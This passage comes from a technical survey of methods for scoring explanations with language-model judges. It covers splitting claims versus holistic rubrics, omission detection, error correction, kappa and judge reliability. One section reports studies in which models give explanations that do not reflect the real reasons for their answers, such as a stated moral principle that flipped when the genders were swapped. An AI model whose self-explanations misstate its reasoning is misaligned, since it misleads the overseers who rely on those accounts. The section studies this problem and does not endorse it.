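Without verdicts on individual claims, a mark of 3 could mean that an explanation left out half of the attack, or that it described the whole attack but named the wrong file. A security team should search the logs for more steps in the first case, and might be cleaning up the wrong file in the second.

The mark also combines precision and recall in unknown proportions. "The attacker copied files to an outside server" follows from a full account of the theft, so under strict entailment it deserves a 5, even though it doesn't say which files or how. The instruction to reward attack behavior and traces should lower that mark by an unknown amount.

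Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTONE*, scored the same attack reports at two levels of detail. A judge graded how well each report described each step of the attack (correct, partial or absent) and checked which individual facts the report stated. Reports written from system events alone scored 73% on the descriptions, and reports written from articles about similar attacks scored 72%. Recall of individual facts was 62% for the first group and 52% for the second, so reports that look equal on the coarser score can differ quite a lot in content. Neither score shows how often the reports named the attack, which Huang and colleagues measured separately. The first group named it in only 32% of cases, and the second in 91%.

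Three of the researchers agreed with the judge on 88% to 90% of the grades and 88% to 98% of the facts, but they could see the judge's answers while deciding, which probably raised the agreement.

The single mark saves a lot of work, because Anand and colleagues needed just one paragraph per attack and one question per explanation, and had no list of claim types to design. A holistic judge can also respond to anything in the text. Given the race data, it might have detected the wrong order of the pit stops or the invented title fight, which Santillana's checker could not detect. Using both would be sensible where the budget allows, with the claims providing the score and the holistic judge looking for errors that the claim types don't cover.

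### Correct facts and the model's own reasons

Both studies test whether an explanation agrees with what happened, not whether it gives the reasons behind the model's own output. A model might judge an overcut successful only because it associates Verstappen with winning, and then list the correct pit laps as its evidence. All the claims in its explanation would be supported, but the explanation would omit the real reason for its answer.

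The word "faithfulness" is confusing because it is used for both ideas. Santillana uses it for agreement with the data. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation with perfect precision and recall could still be unfaithful in their sense.

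In the attack study, Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models' written reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence", although the activity was harmless. Relying on names would also produce a correct verdict whenever a real attacker used a suspicious name, and the explanation could then match the record perfectly. But the attacker could avoid detection by renaming the file. This evidence comes only from the models' written reasoning, since Anand and colleagues didn't rename the files to see whether the verdicts changed.

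Recording what a model looked at helps a little. *LEGION* (2026) scores an agent's final report and, separately, the share of attack events the agent came across while investigating. If the report describes an event the agent never came across, the agent must have guessed. But an event the agent did come across may not have influenced its conclusion.

The pit laps in a race are the same whichever model explains them, but there is no such fixed record of a model's reasons for its own decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these reasons depend on the particular model and on how its decisions change when someone intervenes, so researchers have to test the model's behavior rather than write the correct answers once and reuse them.

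Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this by asking whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question that differs in one or two details. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

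Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

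In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle evidently hadn't decided the answer. Checking the explanation against the facts of the scenario would have found nothing wrong, because the numbers were equal.

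These tests have their own weaknesses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses only questions with two possible answers, and its result depends on which similar questions the researchers choose. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) instead has a model edit the input in a way that should change its answer, then checks whether the answer does change. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that deleting a comma can change a model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited words were the reason for the original one.

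## Splitting the prediction, the reference or neither: a controlled comparison

Santillana's claim checker and Anand and colleagues' single mark are hard to compare, because they scored different explanations of different events. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave the same judges the same texts and changed only the instructions and the output they asked for. (An earlier version had the title *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*.)

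The judge reads a question, a reference and a prediction, and labels the whole prediction "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A prediction that is correct but leaves out part of the reference should get "partially supported".

### Four sets of instructions

| Design | What the judge has to do | What it lists in its output |
|---|---|---|
| Split the prediction | Split the prediction into atomic claims and check each one against the reference | All claims, supported claims, unsupported claims |
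| Holistic rubric | Assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting anything | Unsupported or missing points |
| Split the reference | Split the reference into atomic claims and check whether the prediction covers each one | All claims, covered claims, missing claims |
| Split both | Do both of the splitting tasks | All six lists of claims |

In each design, the judge splits the text, checks the claims and picks the label in a single call. Zhang scored only the label. No program counts the claims, so the designs don't produce precision or recall, and the judge has to combine its findings into a label without a fixed rule.

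Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite tried all four designs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried only the first two.

### Labels made from existing datasets

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and made two predictions per question, which gives 400 rows per dataset. One prediction is always an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". The other depends on the dataset:

- **TruthfulQA** has questions that people often get wrong. The second prediction is a wrong answer, typically a common misconception, labelled "unsupported".
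- **ASQA** has ambiguous questions, and its references answer several readings of each one. The second prediction gives only the first half of the short answers, labelled "partially supported".
- **QAMPARI** is one of the list datasets from the LongRecall tests. The second prediction is the first half of the list, also labelled "partially supported".

Every design got at least 94% of the copies right, so the differences between designs come from the other half of the rows. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%, and a simple check for whether the two texts were identical would score 100% on ASQA and QAMPARI. High accuracy on those two datasets is good evidence that a judge enforces strict completeness, but weak evidence that it can handle realistic answers.

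### Accuracy and cost

| Dataset | Judge | Split the prediction (%) | Holistic rubric (%) | Split the reference (%) | Split both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 99.25 | 99.50 | 98.25 |
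| | GPT-4.1 | 92.75 | 99.75 | 99.50 | 98.75 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.25 | 99.50 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.00 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98.00 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93.00 | 95.50 | 96.75 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.50 | 94.50 | – | – |

On ASQA, splitting the reference clearly works best and splitting the prediction works worst. GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the incomplete answers when it split the reference, 46.5% with the rubric, and only 16% when it split the prediction. Its overall score when splitting the prediction was 56.5%, barely better than accepting every answer.

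One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The incomplete prediction gives only the first date. Opus labelled the prediction "supported" when it split the prediction, and "partially supported" when it split the reference or used the rubric.

Every design except splitting the prediction scores close to the ceiling on QAMPARI, presumably because a missing name is easy to notice in a short list. The order of the first two designs reverses on TruthfulQA, where splitting the prediction beats the rubric for all four judges, though the gap is small. For Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet, splitting the prediction did better on 12 questions and the rubric on none, a statistically significant difference. For Opus and GPT-4.1, the two designs differed on only four questions.

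Some of the rubric's errors on TruthfulQA may be milder than they look. One question is which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the misconception is that you have to drive on the right. With the rubric, Opus called the misconception partially supported, which counts as an error even though Opus didn't fully accept it.

The table below gives the average number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per call for Opus.

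| Dataset | Split the prediction | Holistic rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 570 | 493 | 631 | 852 |
| QAMPARI | 803 | 511 | 862 | 1,258 |
| TruthfulQA | 336 | 365 | 327 | 431 |

Across the three judges, splitting the reference takes 28% to 29% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA, which seems worthwhile for a gain of 12 to 21 points of accuracy. On QAMPARI it takes 63% to 69% more tokens and adds almost no accuracy. Splitting both texts takes the most tokens in every case, and on ASQA it is less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

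### Why splitting the prediction could hide omissions

Zhang hypothesizes that checking an answer claim by claim can make the judge miss omissions but helps it notice contradictions. The first effect would explain the ASQA result, because every claim in a correct but incomplete answer passes and the list of claims doesn't include what the answer left out. The second would explain the TruthfulQA result. None of the experiments directly tests what happens inside the judge.

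Zhang tested some simpler explanations for the gap on small samples of 40 to 50 rows. The original prompt for splitting the prediction doesn't mention completeness, while the rubric does, so Zhang wrote two more versions of each prompt. One new version of the splitting prompt asks for "factual accuracy and completeness". Opus still scored 78% on ASQA with each of the three splitting prompts, compared with 88% to 94% with the three rubrics. Limiting the output to 128, 256 or 512 tokens didn't close the gap either.

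To test the effect of output format, Zhang gave the judge the rubric, told it not to split anything, and asked for the same output fields as the design that splits the prediction. On 50 ASQA rows, Opus got 40 right, compared with 39 when it split the prediction and 44 with the ordinary rubric. GPT-4.1 got 31, compared with 29 and 36. Zhang concludes that matching the format doesn't close the gap. But the format may explain most of the gap, since changing only the fields removed most of the rubric's advantage. The differences are only a few rows, so they can't settle the question.

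The fields may matter because only some of the prompts have one for missing content. All three versions of the rubric have a field for "unsupported or missing points", and splitting the reference uses one for missing claims. None of the three prompts that split the prediction has such a field. The wording check changed the instructions but kept this difference.

The order of the fields also complicates the hypothesis. Every prompt asks for the label before the lists of claims, so a judge that follows this order chooses its label before it writes any claims. About three quarters of the outputs from the design that splits the prediction contained only these fields. If a list of claims helps the judge in these cases, the judge must have worked the list out before writing it down. It seems at least as likely that the judge learns what to look for from the instructions and field names. Putting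 the label last would be an easy way to test this.

### The ranking under a person's labels

The Sydney Harbour Bridge answer gives the date the question asked for, and many people would call it fully correct. Zhang labelled 60 rows, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported.

| Judge | Labels used | Split the prediction (of 60) | Holistic rubric (of 60) | Split the reference (of 60) |
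|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | Zhang's | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | Zhang's | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | Zhang's | 55 | 53 | 52 |

For all three judges, the ranking of the designs reverses completely between the two standards, because the better a judge is at detecting omissions, the more often it disagrees with someone who doesn't mind them.

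The rows come from one person, who may have seen the judges' verdicts, and the first two designs are only one or two rows apart. Some of Zhang's labels are also generous. One answer about the Android release of the game *Fortnite* gives only the date for Samsung phones, although the reference has later dates for other phones. Someone with a different phone would probably call that answer incomplete.

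Opus and Sonnet each wrote new answers to 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled all their full answers "supported" without checking that they were complete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Many of the answers probably did leave something out, so the judges may have been right. But if such a strict standard labels nearly every answer "partially supported", the label is of little use for telling which answers are better. Recall would still separate an answer that covers nine tenths of the reference from one that covers a third.

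### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that judges need a list of what a text should contain. The paper studies notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. Its benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has one clean note and one with a single error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one.

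The table shows how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than the clean one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

| Judge | Missing facts | Added or altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight holistic designs | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| List the transcript's facts, then check each one in separate steps | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| One call that lists and checks the facts, with room to reason | 0.670 | 0.978 |

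The holistic judges were very good at spotting content that didn't belong in the note but poor at noticing omissions. Listing the transcript's facts, which amounts to splitting the reference, largely reversed this pattern. These results closely resemble Zhang's, although the texts are much longer and only one fact is missing.

On a smaller set of notes, a holistic judge scored 0.570 for missing facts and 0.634 when it also received the list of facts. A judge that had to mark each fact as present or absent scored 0.786. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts, but the exact split is uncertain because the 0.634 comes from a single run.

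The single call in the last row needed an allowance for reasoning. Without one, it scored only 0.549 on missing facts, even though its prompt tells the judge to list the facts and check them one at a time. Zhang's designs put the label first, so they may not have got the full benefit of splitting.

The comparison may be circular, because Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing the transcript's facts, and their best method does the same. Zhang's ASQA test has this problem too. Fox and colleagues answer that a separate recipe, with its own prompts and its own list of facts, did about as well. A physician also sided with their method on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best holistic judge, but the physician was one of the paper's authors.

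These results also show that recall barely changes when a note omits one fact. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a missing fact covered 92.9%. Fox and colleagues caught more omissions with the same verdicts by flagging any note that lacked a fact graded critical. With false alarms on 2.1% of clean notes, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for a cut-off on average recall. Even their most sensitive method, the single call, caught only 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes.

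Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared elaborate ways of finding missing information with a single prompt, which did surprisingly well. That prompt asks the model to list the covered and missing facts, so it is much closer to splitting the reference than to a holistic mark, and its success is weaker evidence against splitting than it first seems. The most elaborate method compares individual claims in pairs. With 10 claims in the answer and 40 in the sources, it needs 2 × 10 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,360 comparisons. The single prompt needs far less computation, though Dejl and colleagues found it less robust and its output less detailed.

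### Does splitting help to catch false claims?

The usual argument for splitting the prediction is that a judge can overlook one error in a mostly correct text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls this dilution of the error signal. *CREDENCE* describes how evidence that strongly supports two parts of a claim can lead a judge to accept a false third part.

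The experiments give this argument only limited support. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small fact-checking model, splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that the effect depends on the judge and on the length of the text. The table shows some of their results for balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts.

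| Texts | Judge | Whole (%) | Split with FActScore's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 57.9 |

Splitting helped AlignScore, the weakest judge, a little, but mostly made the stronger judges worse. VeriScore's prompt, which produces fewer claims, raised GPT-4o mini to 67.3% on the ChatGPT answers, so part of the loss comes from splitting too finely.

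Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

Change in accuracy = A(claims) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the judge's accuracy on the separate claims or on the whole text, e is the error from searching for evidence once, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for every claim. Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on claims gains 0.80 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.11. A strong judge whose accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.94 loses about 0.06. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error terms, so the formula is a plausible explanation but can't predict a result.

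The comparison included texts of one to nine sentences to test the effect of length. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine claims. Most explanations are longer than one sentence, so moderate splitting is likely to help with them.

Two other studies point to further ways splitting can go wrong. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 when each claim came with its own matching evidence, but barely changed it on the same dataset when every claim came with the same evidence. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions were about side issues and distracted the model.

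Most of these studies combine the verdicts on the claims into one label for the whole text, as *Atomic-SNLI* and Srikanth and Rudinger did. Like Zhang, they found that splitting the prediction doesn't reliably make that label more accurate and often makes a good judge worse. They don't show that precision, which keeps the verdicts separate, is a bad measure of how much of a text is correct.

### Choosing what to split

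A judge should split the prediction to find false statements in an explanation, and the reference to find omissions. When both matter, two separate calls look safer than one. Zhang's judges did worse on ASQA when they split both texts in one call than when they split only the reference. *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models for professional work, describes a language-model judge for legal answers that runs the two checks independently so that a mistake in one can't affect the other. Its precision and recall criteria, drawn from an expert answer, agreed with four legal experts much better than a single overall rating did, which correlated with them at only about 0.35. The same team developed and tested the method.

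On ASQA, separate calls for the two texts would take Opus about 1,200 tokens per prediction, 2.4 times as many as the rubric. More elaborate designs can require far more computation. *SESSE* (2026) breaks the comparison of two answers into many small questions and needs about 282 calls per example. With capable judges, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a holistic judge that reasons step by step.

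The main benefit of paying more for the step-by-step method is a record that someone can check. In the clinical study, a flag from this method names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, while a flag from the single call is only a score below 10. When the step-by-step method flagged a real note with a confirmed omission, it named that omission three quarters of the time. A doctor can look up one named fact much faster than they can reread a whole transcript.

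A holistic rubric can provide some of this too. Opus, using the rubric, named the start date of the arch as the missing point in the Sydney Harbour Bridge answer. But a rubric doesn't require the judge to list everything it checked, so a reader can't tell whether the answer included an unmentioned fact or the judge overlooked it.

Zhang recommends reporting a holistic rubric's results before splitting texts into atomic claims. This is sensible when the evaluation needs only one label per text, but precision and recall still require atomic claims. The rubric should explicitly include completeness and have the judge list missing points, and it should be tested on texts that people have labelled by the evaluation's intended standard.

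## How judge errors distort the score and how to correct it

A judge that makes mistakes shifts the measured precision by an amount that simple arithmetic can predict. Let p be a text's true precision. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of the claims that follow from the reference and a share f of those that don't. The observed precision, s, adds the correct acceptances to the false ones:

s = pt + (1 − p)f

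Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct claims (t = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2). A text with a true precision of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and one with a true precision of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The real gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.28 because every gap is multiplied by t − f, which is 0.7 here.

This judge underrates good texts and overrates bad ones. The score is exactly right at p = f / (1 − t + f) = 0.67, where false acceptances and false rejections cancel. Someone who tested the judge only on texts of about that quality would wrongly conclude that the choice of judge doesn't affect the score.

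The same formula applies to recall, but with its own values of t and f, because the judge compares claims with the prediction, which may be harder or easier to read than the reference. Precision and recall therefore need separate corrections before being combined into F1.

### Recovering the true precision

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (s − f) / (t − f)

An observed 0.83 becomes 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to judge models. Both use the medical terms, calling t the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity.

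To estimate t and f, people label a sample of claims, and the researcher counts how often the judge accepts each kind. A small sample gives rough estimates, and the confidence interval has to include that roughness. The approximate variance of the corrected score is:

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here n is the number of claims the judge scored, m₁ the number of human-labelled claims that follow from the reference, and m₀ the number that don't. With 1,000 scored claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the correction raises the observed 0.83 to 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.98. The uncorrected interval is 0.81 to 0.85, which is much narrower but does not contain the true value. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues with samples of this size, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected one contained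 it about 95% of the time.

Dividing by (t − f)² makes a weak judge nearly useless. With t = 0.7 and f = 0.5, the same number of labels gives an interval of ±0.43. The correction can also produce impossible values. For example, an observed score of 0.15 with f = 0.2 gives a negative precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

The variance formula also assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same explanation share a subject and often contain the same mistake. The bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the data, can account for this dependence if it resamples whole explanations.

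### Is the judge worth correcting?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. But the corrected score in that example is zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes half of it. For the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 and a true precision of 0.5, their formula requires about 390 labels, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of claims.

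A researcher could get an equally narrow interval by skipping the judge and averaging those 390 human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that, for a judge equally accurate on both kinds of claim, the correction beats human labelling alone at a precision of 0.5 only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

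The judge therefore saves labelling mainly when researchers estimate t and f once and reuse them for many systems. The systems can differ in precision, but t and f must be the same for all of them, and often they aren't.

### When the error rates change

Suppose two systems both have a true precision of 0.5, and the judge accepts 90% of true claims from each. The second system's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge accepts 40% of its false claims but only 20% of the first system's. The observed scores are 0.55 for the first system and 0.65 for the second. Correcting both with the first system's false-acceptance rate, f = 0.2, gives 0.50 and 0.64, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14 even though the systems are equally precise. A judge that favors its own writing causes the same problem, because its error rates depend on which system wrote the text.

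The judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake. When GPT-4.1 split the prediction in Zhang's experiment, it caught nearly all the misconceptions but missed most of the incomplete ASQA answers. A single f averages over such cases, so it changes whenever a system starts making different mistakes.

Claim-level scores of biographies suggest that t and f vary between the systems being scored. If t and f were constant, the error s − p would be a linear function of p. Min and colleagues' LLaMA judge had errors of 1.4, 0.4 and 9.9 points on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. These errors don't fit a straight line, regardless of whether each score was too high or too low.

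*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. Two judges marked answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's when Mistral Large is the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
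| No correction | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Correction with shared t and f | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Correction with separate t and f | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++ | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (t − f was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen). Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false result, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The math result is in a way more worrying, because the shared correction reported a gap that didn't exist even though t − f was reasonable for both models and did not differ significantly between them.

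PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, did best. The basic method starts from the judge's score and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample. PPI++ also adjusts the judge's weight, so when the judge is poor, the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. The labels must come from the system being scored, because the judge's error can differ between systems. Suppose the labelled sample comes from another system, with a true precision of 0.5 that the judge scores as 0.55. The basic method then subtracts 0.05. If the text being scored has a true precision of 0.9 and the judge gives it 0.83, the corrected score is 0.78, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected score.

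Fiedler recommends that papers publish t, f and t − f for each system, with intervals, and draw weaker conclusions when t − f is low or differs between systems. For explanations, this means labelling some claims from every system, and preferably from every topic. This extra labelling gives up much of the saving, but I see no safe way to avoid it when the systems' scores are close.

### Agreement and kappa

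Most papers validate a judge by reporting how often its verdicts match human labels. This percentage can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which one of two labels applies to 95% of the items. Two raters who each gave that label 95% of the time at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

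Cohen's kappa, from a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen, takes chance into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example, it is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but also handles more than two raters and missing labels.

Kappa still depends on the texts as well as the judge. For the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.70 if half of the claims follow from the reference. If nine tenths of them follow, agreement rises to 89% but kappa falls to 0.53, even though t and f are the same. Neither agreement nor kappa can go into the correction formula, so readers can't correct the score if a paper reports only kappa. The four counts behind kappa (accepted and rejected claims, among those that follow and those that don't) fit in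 a small table, and readers can calculate t, f, agreement and kappa from them.

### The alternative annotator test

Kappa has no natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result, based on whether the judge matches a group of people about as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
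2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
3. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share of wins and ties is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person, with an adjustment for running several tests.
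5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge agrees better on 10 of 100 items, the person agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, their shares are 0.85 and 0.90, so the judge's deficit is 0.05. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of ε = 0.2 for experts. The deficit is three standard errors below that, so the judge beats this person. With ε = 0.1, their value for crowd workers, the deficit is only one standard error below the allowance, and the judge fails. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

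Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt and the full data, no model passed on SummEval, where people rate summaries, or on MT-Bench, where they compare chatbot conversations. Almost all the models passed on four other datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt usually helped, and two models then passed on SummEval. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases.

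The results for separate qualities are more relevant to explanations. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency (the summary's factual accuracy). Consistency is the closest of the four to whether a claim follows from a reference, so a pass for overall quality is little evidence that a model can judge this.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, and crowdsourced data often doesn't meet this requirement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement rises by less than 10%.

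Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges using a standard step-by-step prompt passed the test in 35% of model-dataset pairs. They passed in 47% when each used its best prompt, but choosing the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results makes a lucky pass more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. On a set of photographs with known labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when human labels are reliable.

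People may not agree well on entailment labels. On ChaosNLI, a set of entailment questions, agreement between human labelers was low, with an alpha of only 0.28, compared with 0.60 on SummEval. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, and find that a judge answering at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Low agreement also makes the correction formula less reliable, because the formula treats the human label as the truth. If the people who label the sample are lenient about what follows from a text, a strict judge will appear to have a low t.

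### Conflicts between the reference and the judge's knowledge

A claim can follow from the reference and still contradict what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on such cases. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible alternative. They then wrote one sentence that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge had to accept whichever sentence matched the reference it was given.

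This task is trivial if the judge reads the reference. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, where it generally fell the most.

| Judge | Original reference (%) | Random replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama scored lower, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the sentences that contradicted the replacement reference. In the error model, t falls sharply and f rises. Plausible replacements lowered scores less, with GPT-4o dropping from 99.1% to 77.1%.

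Two further results support the idea that the judge's own knowledge causes the accuracy gap. The gap nearly disappeared when the replacement matched that knowledge, and it was smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model has less settled knowledge.

Prompting helped only partly. Stronger instructions to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Step-by-step reasoning increased that drop to 66.2 points, although it reduced the drop for plausible replacements on all four datasets. Lee, Hwang and colleagues suggest training judges on examples of conflict but did not test this.

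They conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. That seems too pessimistic, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one. *Task Matters* (2025) also found GPT-4o favouring its own knowledge, in a small check of 50 examples, and warns that stronger models may be worse. But its evidence about GPT-5.2 comes from more general tests of conflicting information, not from judging, so the direct test of GPT-5 deserves more weight.

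All of these experiments used short factual answers. Explanations of unusual behavior could cause similar trouble, because a reference may describe something unlikely, such as a model that refuses medical questions only in English. Researchers can test the judge on their own material by changing "English" to "Spanish" in both the reference and the matching claim. With the changed reference, the judge should accept the changed claim and reject the original one. If it fails either check, researchers need to estimate t and f separately for surprising claims or replace the judge.

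### Different verdicts on repeated runs

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same claim. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, which is close to checking whether a claim follows from a reference. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) and its balanced accuracy against human labels.

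| Judge | Self-agreement | One run (%) | Majority of three runs (%) | Randomness off (%) |
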